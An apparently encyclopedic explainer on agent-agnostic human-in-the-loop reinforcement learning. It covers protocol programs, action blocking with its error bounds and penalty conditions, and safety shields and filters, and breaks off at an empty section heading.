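# Agent-agnostic human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning

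## What does it mean to train an agent without looking inside it?

Agent-agnostic human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning lets a person guide a computer program that learns by trial and error, without using any knowledge of how that program works inside. The person can change only the situations the program receives, the actions it sends out and the rewards that come back. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues gave the idea its general form in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Abel and colleagues had presented the work in 2016 at a workshop on interactive learning machines at NIPS, a machine-learning conference.

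Abel and colleagues open with a robot that learns household chores. Its engineers move it from simulation to practice rooms to real houses, adjust its rewards and sensors along the way, and step in before it damages itself, breaks something valuable or hurts somebody. Most existing methods for giving such help each suited one particular learning algorithm, and they wanted a framework that could help any algorithm. A simple version of the robot can illustrate how the framework works. It has to carry a cup from the dining room to the kitchen sink, through a hall with a staircase going down.

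### How an agent learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which is the learning program, and an environment, which is everything the program acts on. The robot's environment includes its own wheels and gripper as well as the house. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes the situation ("in the hall, holding the cup"), and returns an action ("go to the kitchen"). The environment then produces a new state and a numerical reward, but nobody tells the agent which action would have been right.

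The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Abel and colleagues write as M = (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T is the transition function: T(s, a, s′) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. If the robot's wheels slip one time in twenty, "go to the kitchen" leads from the hall to the kitchen with probability 0.95 and leaves the robot in the hall with probability 0.05.
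- R is the reward function. Say R(s, a) is 1 for putting the cup in the sink, −100 for driving down the stairs and 0 for everything else.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times its face value.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, and not on how the robot got there.

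A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Two functions help with this. The value V(s) is the sum the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the sum it can expect if it takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. A star marks the values under the best possible policy, and these satisfy

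Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V∗(s′), where V∗(s) is the largest Q∗(s, a) over all actions a.

With γ = 0.9 and wheels that never slip, a robot holding the cup has a V∗ of 1 in the kitchen, 0.9 in the hall and 0.81 in the dining room. In the hall, Q∗ is 0.9 for going on to the kitchen, 0.729 for turning back and −100 for the stairs. If the robot knew these three values, it would only need to choose the action with the largest one. But it starts without them, and on its own it can discover the −100 only by driving down the stairs, which is a reason to have a person nearby.

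Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates of Q∗ and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the robot puts the cup in the sink, the entry for that action rises to 0.5. The next time it drives from the hall to the kitchen, it gets no reward, but the entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 because the kitchen now has some value. Repeated trips carry the value back to the dining room. To find the sink, the robot has to try actions whose value it has not yet learned. This is called exploration, and a common method is to pick a random action some fraction of the time. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) notes that basic methods could need millions of samples to find an optimal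 policy.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function, often a neural network, that gives a probability for each action. After the robot has acted for a while, the algorithm changes the function's parameters so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable.

Algorithms also differ in whose behaviour they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm, such as a basic policy-gradient method, learns from what its current policy does, so its data become outdated when the policy changes. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from other behaviour, such as that of an older version of the policy or a person with a joystick. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the highest value in the table for the next state, whatever action the robot takes there.

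### A program between the agent and the house

These algorithms differ, but they all connect to the environment in the same way, and Abel and colleagues rely only on that connection. They treat the agent as a function L : S × R → A, which takes a state and a reward and returns an action. The function has memory, so its output for the same input can change as it learns, and it may also involve chance. For example, when a Q-learner receives the kitchen state and a reward of 0, it corrects the table entry for the move it has just made and returns its next action. A policy-gradient learner would store the reward and use it later, but nothing outside L depends on this difference.

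The human is also modeled as a function, H, which maps information to advice. Abel and colleagues don't specify what form the information or advice must take. The information could be the whole history of states, actions and rewards, together with an action the agent has just proposed. The advice could be an action, either the proposed one if the person accepts it or a different one if not.

A third function, the protocol program P, connects L and H. P takes a state and a reward and returns an action, just as an agent does, so engineers can put it wherever they would have put the agent. Internally, P may call L, H, or both any number of times. To the agent, P takes the place of the environment. The design problem is to write a P that collects more discounted reward from the real environment than L would collect alone. P may give the agent different rewards if that helps it learn.

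The two shortest programs hand over control completely:

```
AgentControl(s, r):
    return L(s, r)

HumanControl(s, r):
    return H(s, r)
```

AgentControl is ordinary reinforcement learning. In HumanControl, a person drives the robot by remote control. HumanControl never calls L, so the agent learns nothing while the person drives. Adding a call to L would not fully solve this, because L takes only a state and a reward and cannot be given an action that someone else chose.

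Because P has the same inputs and outputs as an agent, one protocol program can also contain another. The engineers could wrap L in a program that simplifies the robot's states, then pass the wrapped agent to a program that trains it in simulation, without rewriting either program.

### Three channels and seven combinations

P can alter the state and the reward on their way to the agent, and the action on its way to the environment. Abel and colleagues count each combination of one or more of these signals as a family of protocols, which makes seven families. They call the three that alter a single signal state manipulation, reward shaping and action pruning. Action pruning, or blocking, means stopping a proposed action before it reaches the environment. The table shows examples of all seven families for the cup robot.

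| Channels changed | What the person might do |
|---|---|
| State | Mark the top of the stairs as "edge" in the robot's state |
| Action | Send "stay" to the wheels when the robot proposes the stairs |
| Reward | Add a small reward when the robot reaches the hall with the cup |
| State and action | Mark the edge, and also cap the robot's speed near it |
| State and reward | Mark the edge, and also subtract a little for going near it |
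| Action and reward | Stop the robot at the stairs and send a penalty |
| State, action and reward | Replace the house with a simulator for a while |

Abel and colleagues leave combinations of the families to future work, where they guess powerful teaching methods will be found. But the families already overlap more than the list suggests. The blocking program in their paper stops the action, sends the agent a penalty and repeats the old state. They also classify training in simulation as state manipulation, although a simulator supplies the rewards as well and keeps the agent's actions from reaching the house.

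### Changing the state

For state manipulation Abel and colleagues give only a mapping, φ, from the real state to the version that the agent receives. The program it implies is one line long:

```
ManipulateState(s, r):
    return L(φ(s), r)
```

Suppose the robot's state records the room (three possibilities), whether it holds the cup (two) and the hour of the day (twenty-four). That makes 144 states. A φ that drops the hour leaves six states. With five actions, the Q-table shrinks from 720 entries to 30, and whatever the robot learns at nine in the morning also applies at ten.

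Engineers normally fix such a mapping before learning starts. A protocol program instead lets the person supply features during learning, for instance by marking the edge of the stairs whenever the robot comes near. The person can stop later, and Abel and colleagues suggest that by then the agent might have learned to generate the feature on its own. They call programs that gradually hide confusing features or highlight relevant ones a promising direction, but they did not test any.

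The mapping can also remove too much information. If φ gave the same description to the middle of the hall and the top of the stairs, driving forward would sometimes be harmless and sometimes bring a penalty of 100, and nothing in the agent's input would distinguish the two cases. The signals reaching the agent would then no longer form an MDP, even though the house still did. The person has to notice this without being able to check how the agent interprets its input.

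### Training in simulation

The program for simulation is longer. M∗ is a simulator of the real task, with its own transition function T∗ and reward function R∗, and η is a record of everything that has happened in the simulator.

```
TrainInSimulation(s, r):
    s_sim, r_sim = s, r
    while H(η) is not "agent is ready":
        a = L(s_sim, r_sim)
        add (s_sim, r_sim, a) to η
        draw r_sim from R*(s_sim, a)
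        draw s_sim from T*(s_sim, a)
    return L(s, r)
```

The program receives one state and one reward from the house. Before sending an action back, it runs the agent in the simulator, perhaps for a million steps, while the person follows the record. Once the person declares the agent ready, the loop ends and the agent's actions go to the real wheels. The agent receives no message about the change. It keeps receiving states and rewards as before, but they now come from the house instead of the simulator.

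The method depends on the person's verdict, which is based on the agent's behaviour in the simulator. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) counts the "sim-to-real gap" among the field's basic challenges, because a simulation always leaves out aspects of the real world, and these omissions sometimes prevent a policy from transferring. If the simulated hall has no rug, even a thousand faultless deliveries there don't show how the robot will handle one. Engineers accept the risk because collecting real samples is slow and expensive. The framework partly addresses this risk by letting the person stay involved after saying "ready", with another protocol program guarding the robot's first real trips.

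### What the framework takes for granted

Abel and colleagues assume that the agent's environment is an MDP with a fully observed state. Real houses rarely fit this assumption. For example, a robot in the hall cannot observe whether a child is coming up the stairs, and the framework does not account for such hidden facts separately.

They also assume that the human knows roughly how the program will use the advice and makes a good-faith effort to help. This excludes a saboteur, as well as a well-meaning resident who thinks the buttons on the remote control rate the cleanliness of the kitchen when they actually set the robot's reward. A person acting in good faith can still be wrong about where the danger lies.

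During learning, the human can influence the agent only through the protocol program. Abel and colleagues describe both the agent and the environment as black boxes to the human, which seems slightly at odds with their remark that a person "informed about the task" writes the program. The sensible reading is that the person may know a lot about the task but cannot access the agent's internals or modify the environment.

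No human took part in the paper's experiments. Abel and colleagues reasoned that a real person would have a huge amount of work to do and could slow training unacceptably, so they wrote programs to do the person's job. In a simplified version of the video game Pong, a program checked whether an action would push the paddle over a speed limit. In a puzzle about a taxi, a fixed rule stopped the taxi from dropping off its passenger in the wrong place. The experiments therefore show what oversight achieves when the overseer never tires or changes their mind. Retzlaff and colleagues report that such stand-ins remain common during development, but warn that real people's interventions are not always correct or even beneficial, and that people may need special training and a good interface to give them.

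### Why give up the view inside?

The practical reason for not looking inside the agent is that it saves work. Researchers with a hard problem try many different algorithms. Some build a model of the environment and plan with it, and some approximate the best policy while others approximate a value function. Abel and colleagues point out that adapting a teaching method to each algorithm takes substantial effort. For example, a method that writes advice into the Q-table does not work if the team switches to a policy-gradient learner without one. A program at the boundary between the agent and its environment does not need to change. Abel and colleagues add that teaching methods and learning algorithms are both becoming more complex, and that keeping them in separate modules limits the complexity of the whole design.

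"Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning" gives a theoretical reason for not looking inside the agent as well. If the agent can be anything, one can ask how much a teacher must know about the environment to help any agent learn, and the paper proves one result of this kind, about blocking. Writing old and new teaching methods as programs of the same form also makes them easier to compare.

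These are good reasons, but they establish only that a protocol program runs with every learner, which follows from the types of the functions. The claim that it helps every learner equally would need separate evidence.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The agent cannot ask informative questions, so a robot that has mastered the whole route except for one doorway cannot ask about the doorway. The agent also has no model of how the person comes up with advice. A learner built for one kind of advice could allow for the person being wrong one time in ten, whereas an arbitrary learner treats an altered reward like any other. The person does not know what the agent started with, how it explores, how it represents the house or how it learns, so they may spend an afternoon guarding a staircase that the robot would never have gone near.

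### The term and the field in 2025 and 2026

The idea of agent-agnostic training has lasted better than the term. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) still cites the founding paper, and Retzlaff and colleagues cite it for action pruning as a way to guide exploration. But surveys tend to classify methods differently. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi define interactive reinforcement learning as a person tailoring specific elements of the underlying algorithm, which is almost the opposite of the agent-agnostic approach. They sort methods by which element the person tailors: the reward function, the policy, the exploration process or the value function. A person can change the reward from outside the agent, but merging their own value function with the agent's requires access to its internals.

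The best-known branch today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023; journal version July 2025) places RLHF within interactive reinforcement learning and covers only work in which human feedback is the sole source of the agent's objective. This excludes reward shaping and any other guidance that supplements a given objective. It therefore excludes most of what Abel and colleagues wrote about, because the person in their work usually assists an agent whose task already has rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues also want the agent to be able to continue without waiting for the person, but a protocol program that consults H at every step makes it wait.

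The boundary between agent and environment still matters in practice because different kinds of feedback often reach the agent as a numerical reward. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 records on robots that work with people and kept 20 publications from 2020 to 2025. People in these studies gave ratings, preferences, corrections or demonstrations, and the researchers had to convert all of it into a reward score. Training robots in simulation before any person gives feedback is also an established step in this research, much as in the 2017 program.

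Other recent robot work relies on access to the agent's internals. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, in which a person takes over the robot's controls and the system saves the corrected movements in the agent's replay buffers, the stores of past experience from which an off-policy learner learns. The saved movements are a record of what the person did, and the function L has no input for such a record. *OHP-RL* (2026) goes further and lets the person's interventions directly shape the policy's updates. Neither method would work unchanged on a learner of unknown design.

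Even with access to the agent, however, training still demands sustained human effort. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes a "human bottleneck" in training with live takeovers, because somebody has to stay alert the whole time, and fatigue, delay and cost limit how long the training can run. Abel and colleagues had the same concern when they replaced the person with programs.

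## What happens when a human blocks an action, and how accurate must the human be?

Abel and colleagues worked out blocking in more detail than any other part of the framework, and they saw two uses for it. A person can keep the agent from ever taking a catastrophic action, meaning one the overseer will not accept even once, including during training. A person can also block pointless actions so that the agent has fewer things to try.

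### One blocked step

Abel and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a grid in which the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal, −200 in a lava pit and 0 anywhere else. Suppose the agent is in cell 34 (column 3, row 4) and proposes "down". That leads to cell 33, which is ordinary floor, so the person allows the action. From cell 33 the agent proposes "right", which leads to lava. The program keeps this action from reaching the environment and gives the agent its current state, cell 33, with a penalty of −200 or lower. The agent then has to propose another action.

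```
PruneActions(s, r):
    a = L(s, r)
    while Δ(s, a) = 1:
        r = H(s, a)
        a = L(s, r)
    return a
```

Here Δ(s, a) is the person's verdict, 1 for "block" and 0 for "let through", and H(s, a) is the penalty. The loop repeats until the agent proposes an acceptable action, and the environment stays in the same state until then. This does no harm in a grid, but a falling ball or a moving car keeps moving, so the program has to override the agent by sending a different action to the environment.

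The agent's input doesn't show that a person stepped in, so the agent can't distinguish the lava cell from a wall that gives a reward of −200 when touched. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a table initialized to zero lowers its entry for "right" in cell 33 to −100, just as it would after a real fall.

The agent still needs supervision after an action is blocked. If "right" is blocked, a Q-learner that picks randomly among four directions on 20% of its steps will keep proposing it on about one visit in twenty. Abel and colleagues therefore have the program store each blocked pair of state and action and block it automatically from then on. In a small grid, the person can leave once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action once. Larger environments have too many states for such a list, so a classifier trained on the person's decisions, called a Blocker, would have to take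 over.

### How large the penalty has to be

Abel and colleagues ask for an "extreme negative reward" when the agent attempts a catastrophic action, but they don't say how extreme it must be. The penalty needed depends on what else the agent could be doing.

Write r_bad for the penalty and V(s) for the best value the agent can get from state s with the allowed actions. An agent that proposes the same blocked action forever collects

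r_bad + γ r_bad + γ² r_bad + … = r_bad / (1 − γ).

Getting on with the task is the better choice only if this is less than V(s), which gives the condition

r_bad < (1 − γ) V(s).

A single blocked attempt leads to the same condition. If the agent tries the blocked action once and then acts optimally, the value is r_bad + γV(s), which is less than V(s) exactly when r_bad < (1 − γ)V(s).

In the lava grid, the only reward the agent can reach is the 1 at the goal, so V(s) is never negative and any negative penalty satisfies the condition. A penalty of −200 leaves a much wider margin than −0.01, which helps an agent whose estimates are still rough.

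The condition starts to matter when ordinary steps cost something. Take a taxi that pays 1 for every step and has 20 steps to go, with no other reward and γ = 0.95. Then

V(s) = −(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95¹⁹) = −(1 − 0.95²⁰) / 0.05 ≈ −12.8,

and the penalty has to be below 0.05 × −12.8, or about −0.64. With a penalty of −0.01, endless blocked attempts are worth only −0.2. That is far better than −12.8, so the best policy for this taxi is to propose the forbidden action for the rest of time. In the program above, the loop would then never end and the taxi would never move again. With a penalty of −1, endless attempts are worth −20, and the taxi drives.

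The person rarely knows V(s), but can choose a suitable penalty without it. If no allowed action ever brings a reward below some number R_min, then V(s) is at least R_min / (1 − γ), so any penalty below R_min satisfies the condition in every state. For the taxi, any penalty below −1 works.

### How wrong the person can be

So far the person has known exactly where the lava is. Abel and colleagues also consider a person who has useful but incomplete knowledge of the task. They represent this knowledge as a table Q_H of estimates of Q∗ and assume that every entry is within β of the true value:

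|Q∗(s, a) − Q_H(s, a)| ≤ β for every state s and action a.

In each state, the person then blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. Abel and colleagues prove that this rule never blocks an optimal action and that every action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best one.

The proof needs only a few inequalities. Let a∗ be the best action in state s and b the action with the highest estimate. Then

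Q_H(s, a∗) ≥ Q∗(s, a∗) − β ≥ Q∗(s, b) − β ≥ Q_H(s, b) − 2β.

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the person's errors, and the middle step holds because a∗ is at least as good as b. The estimate for a∗ is therefore at most 2β below the highest estimate, so the rule does not block a∗.

Now take any other action a that the rule lets through. Its estimate is at least Q_H(s, b) − 2β, so

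Q∗(s, a) ≥ Q_H(s, a) − β ≥ Q_H(s, b) − 3β ≥ Q_H(s, a∗) − 3β ≥ Q∗(s, a∗) − 4β.

So the rule is certain to block an action only if the action is more than 4β worse than the best one. How accurate the person must be therefore depends on the size of that gap. In the earlier example, the cup robot in the hall can expect 0.9 from the kitchen, 0.729 from turning back and −100 from the stairs. The stairs are 100.9 worse than the kitchen, so the rule is certain to block them as long as β is below about 25. The person could misjudge every value by 25, in a task where a successful delivery earns 1, and still keep the robot off the stairs without ever blocking its way to the kitchen. Turning back is only 0.171 worse than going to the kitchen, so the person would need a β below about 0.043 to be sure of blocking it.

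Preventing catastrophes therefore takes much less knowledge than steering the agent efficiently, which is encouraging for the first of the two uses.

The person must know β, though, because the rule uses it. Suppose the estimates are off by 0.1, so that the person values the kitchen at 0.8 and turning back at 0.829. With the correct β of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.629 and both actions pass. A person who wrongly believes the estimates are accurate to within 0.01 sets the cutoff at 0.809 and blocks the kitchen. The robot can then never deliver the cup, and more training won't help, because it never observes what the blocked action would have led to. A person who is unsure of β should assume a larger value, although this lets more mediocre actions through.

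The assumption is also demanding in that it limits the human's error in every state, including states nobody has thought about. A person who judges 999 situations correctly but mistakes a steep ramp for a good shortcut in the thousandth still has a large β.

### A bound that the proof doesn't support

Abel and colleagues also state their result as a bound on the agent's whole policy. If L_t is the agent's policy after t steps and s_t the state it is in, they write

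V^{L_t}(s_t) ≥ V∗(s_t) − 4β for all times t.

This doesn't follow, because Q∗(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then behaving optimally. The proof shows that each single choice loses at most 4β, but an agent can make a bad choice at every step, and these losses add up.

The smallest counterexample has one state and two actions that both lead back to it. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.6, with γ = 0.9. Always taking the better action is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Taking the worse action once and the better one from then on is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. Suppose β = 0.1 and the person estimates these values at 9.9 and 9.7. Both estimates are within 0.1 of the true values and differ by exactly 2β = 0.2, so the rule blocks neither action. An agent that always takes the worse action gets 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, which is below the stated lower bound of 9.6.

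The correct bound is easy to find. Let D be the largest possible gap between V∗ and the value of the agent's policy in any state. The agent loses at most 4β with its current choice and at most D, discounted by γ, from the next step on. So D ≤ 4β + γD, which gives

D ≤ 4β / (1 − γ).

In the example, this is 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the agent that always takes the worse action loses exactly 4. With γ = 0.99, the loss could reach 400β.

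The original bound holds if it is read as covering an agent that makes one mistake and then acts optimally. This reading fits the text, since Abel and colleagues describe the result as a limit on the size of the agent's mistakes, and their proof ends with a claim about single actions. The error in the bound matters most to someone who wants to know how badly an agent can do while it is still learning. It matters less for the agent's final performance, because the rule never removes an optimal action, so an agent that learns well can still reach V∗.

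Even the corrected bound assumes that the agent eventually proposes an acceptable action. An agent that proposes blocked actions forever never executes a bad action, but it achieves nothing. The penalty has to satisfy the earlier condition to rule this out.

### Two small experiments

The first experiment tested blocking as protection against catastrophes. Abel and colleagues used Catcher, the simplified Pong game, in which the agent receives numbers describing the game instead of images. Catcher has no catastrophes, so they created one by giving a large negative reward whenever the paddle went over a speed limit. They compared an agent that had the blocking program with one that had to learn about the limit by breaking it. Both agents learned with an open-source version of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a then state-of-the-art policy-gradient method.

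Over 16 trials of 400,000 actions, the agent without blocking did far worse at first but had nearly caught up by the end, as it learned to avoid high speeds. Its total return was still around five times worse. Abel and colleagues call the blocked agent's advantage unsurprising, since it could never incur the large negative reward. The more informative finding may be that blocking did not visibly harm learning, though the evidence comes from one algorithm in one game. TRPO still learned the game even though the agent kept experiencing transitions that make no physical sense, in which a moving paddle suddenly stayed where it was.

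The second experiment used blocking to save time. In Taxi, the agent drives to a passenger, picks them up and drops them off at their destination. Abel and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid with the taxi at (1,1), one passenger at (4,3) and the destination at (2,2). Each blocked attempt to drop the passenger anywhere but the destination carried a penalty of −0.01.

Blocking helps by reducing the number of states the agent can reach. Without blocking, the taxi can leave the passenger on any square, so there are 100 positions for the taxi and 101 for the passenger (100 squares, or inside the taxi), or 10,100 states. With blocking, the passenger can only be at the starting point, in the taxi or at the destination, which leaves at most 300 states.

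Abel and colleagues tested blocking on two very different learners, Q-learning with 20% random actions and R-MAX. R-MAX builds a model of the environment and assumes that anything it hasn't tried often enough yields the highest possible reward. This makes it explore thoroughly, so it gains a lot when there is less to explore. Blocking substantially raised the total reward of both learners, and R-MAX effectively solved the task after a few episodes.

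The penalty of −0.01 may have been too small to satisfy the condition. That depends on the discount factor and the reward for an ordinary step, and the paper gives neither. The good results suggest that the learners didn't get stuck in endless drop-off attempts, but they might have in a version of Taxi that penalized each step and required a long drive.

In both experiments, a program could stop the mistake at the last moment. Abel and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible. A slow car can brake just before an obstacle, but a fast one has too much momentum, so the person would have to recognise the danger well before the crash and block an action that looks harmless when the agent proposes it.

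### Rules in place of judgements

One way to deal with this is to have a computer look ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which people write down the rules the agent must obey, and an algorithm works out which actions to forbid in each situation. The result, called a shield, does the same job as the verdict Δ in the program above, but the human writes rules in advance instead of judging actions along the way.

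Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres as their running example. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inflow valve is open. The agent opens and closes the valve and must learn to keep the heating bill low, without knowing how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in temporal logic, a notation that can express conditions such as "always" and "in the next step". For example, "G(level < 100)" means that the level is below 100 at every step.

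The shield also needs a rough model of the tank, which consists of the flow limits just given. The algorithm uses the rules and the model to build a two-player game, in which one player chooses the valve setting and the other chooses how the water flows within the limits. It then finds all the positions from which the first player can obey the rules forever, whatever the second player does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these positions. The game for the tank has 602 positions, and the computation took less than a second.

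The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 6 litres flow in during that time while nothing flows out. A tank at 93 litres would reach 99, but one at 94 would reach 100 and break the rule. A person watching the tank would see nothing wrong at 93 litres and would have to do this calculation every time.

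Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rules whatever the agent does, and that it interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could lead to a broken rule in some tank that fits the model. Both results depend on the model. If the pump can actually deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 can bring the level to 102, and the proof does not rule this out. People can still make mistakes when they write the rules and the model, but they write them before training starts, and somebody else can check them.

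A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The agent must be able to take this list as input, and the function L in the agent-agnostic framework cannot. A post-posed shield overrides the agent's proposed action if it is unsafe, so it works even when the agent has no information about the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues offer two ways for the agent to learn about an action it proposed after that action is overridden. The agent can assign the action a penalty, as in the lava grid, or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the unsafe action looks as good as the safe one, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. They insist that the shield must stay on after training with either option, because even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions.

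In the shielding experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. A simulated car that learned to drive around a block without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield did not change the score but prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface. In the water tank task, all agents found the best policy, the shielded ones sooner.

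Results were less favorable in a grid with a moving opponent. The agent could rank three actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for overrides found the shortest path. The others settled on a worse route.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) also uses a lava grid, but with slippery floors. On some tiles the agent slips sideways with a probability of 0.1, so almost every move near the lava carries some risk, and actions can't simply be labeled safe or unsafe. For each action, the shield computes the probability that the agent will ever end up in the lava if it takes that action and then plays as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold the user picks. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, averaged over five runs, the shielded agents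 reached high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. The penalty for a fall is only 1, the same size as the reward for reaching the goal, so a policy that falls in now and then can still score fairly well.

A human still has to choose the threshold, though this is a much smaller task than watching every step. The software has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small problems.

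### Does a filter make the final policy worse?

A shield or a person that overrides actions might prevent accidents but leave the agent with a worse policy. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the common view that a post-posed shield, which corrects actions after the agent has chosen them, may force the agent into a safe but suboptimal policy. Pranger and Könighofer likewise warn that such corrections can bias what the agent learns.

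*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this harm is avoidable. It defines a safety filter as any automatic process that monitors proposed actions and overrides the unsafe ones. A perfect filter keeps the agent inside the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. It passes an action unchanged if that action is certain to keep the agent in the set, and otherwise replaces it with one that is. If an agent trains with a perfect filter and finds the best policy for the filtered environment, that policy, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

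The filter executes a safe action whatever the agent proposes, and the agent can get any safe action executed by proposing it. The agent therefore chooses from the same set of actions as someone who knows all the safe ones and picks the best. The two problems have the same equation for the optimal value, so they have the same solution.

This closely resembles the 2β rule. In both cases, the overseer never removes an action that belongs to the best permissible policy, so the agent can still reach that policy. But Oh and colleagues compare the agent with the best safe policy, and a policy that accepts an occasional disaster might earn more reward. They also assume that the filter never changes during training. A program can meet that condition, but a person who becomes more lenient over the day does not, because the agent's environment then keeps changing.

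Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of standard problems: driving to a goal between pillars, and circling quickly inside a walled square. They used five random seeds per method. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car never hit anything during training. A second filter, which needed less computation and relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some accidents, but fewer than either method without a filter. The final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods, and in the circling task the car with the simulating filter also learned considerably faster.

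The results support the theorem, but the emergency manoeuvre took a separate 2 million steps of training in a simulator, compared with 100,000 and 150,000 steps for the tasks. The count of zero accidents covers only the tasks.

The theorem also doesn't cover how easily an agent finds the best policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the action is a steering angle, everything up to 0.5 is safe, and the best angle is 0.3. Proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 all become 0.5, so they all lead to the same next state and reward. An agent that proposes 0.8 and tries slightly different angles sees no change. It has no indication that smaller angles are better, and it may keep proposing 0.8, and steering at 0.5, forever. Markgraf and colleagues call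 this action aliasing. They agree with Oh and colleagues that it doesn't affect the best achievable value. Some learning algorithms suffer from the problem more than others.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. If the executed action is 0.5, the penalty is 0.09 for proposing 0.8 and only 0.01 for proposing 0.6, so the agent can learn which direction to move. A fixed penalty, like the one in the lava grid, is the same at 0.6 as at 1.0 and gives no direction. Earlier studies cited by Markgraf and colleagues found that agents often did better with proportional penalties than with fixed ones or none. The drawbacks are that the agent no longer optimises the original reward alone and that somebody has to choose the penalty's weight.

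*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports that adding a filter only after training often degrades the agent's performance, because the agent's plans and the filter's corrections work against each other. Agents that trained with the filter learned to account for it and performed better, both in simulation and on a real Crazyflie drone. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which studies robots that play against opponents, also describes it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, since the robots then learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

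The clearest damage comes from filters that forbid too much. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), several agents with limited views of their surroundings had to reach targets under one of two shields. The stricter shield restricted movement so much that trained agents did only slightly better than agents moving at random. With the more permissive shield, agents were safer than with no shield and performed at least as well.

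An agent loses less by being cautious when it has learned little. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and can't experiment. With small datasets, the shielded agents learned cautious policies that earned rewards just above zero, but their worst outcomes were better than the unshielded agents' average. With larger datasets, shielded and unshielded agents performed equally well.

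## Can a human add rewards without changing which behaviour is best?

Blocking removes bad actions, but it doesn't show the agent which of the remaining ones leads anywhere. A person can give that kind of guidance through the reward channel. The program that Abel and colleagues give for this has two lines:

```
ManipulateReward(s, r):
    r = H(s, r)
    return L(s, r)
```

The environment supplies the reward r, and H returns the reward the agent receives. H can either replace r with the person's signal or add something to r. It can distort a task that already has a reward only by adding to that reward.

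### The person as the only source of reward

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, uses the person's signal alone. The person watches the agent and rates its behaviour with a number. The agent learns to predict these ratings and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this reward replacement. Asking whether it preserves the best behaviour only makes sense if something links the person's signal to a separate task.

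A TAMER agent chooses the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback, whereas Q-learning adds up rewards over time. Suppose an agent stands three steps from a goal, and a person gives +1 for each step towards it and 0 for each step away. A TAMER agent that predicts this feedback correctly walks straight to the goal, because a step towards it always earns more than a step away. A Q-learner with γ = 0.95 and no other reward gets 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² ≈ 2.9 for walking to the goal, where the episode ends, but 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … ≈ 10.3 for stepping forwards and backwards forever.

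### How an added reward goes wrong

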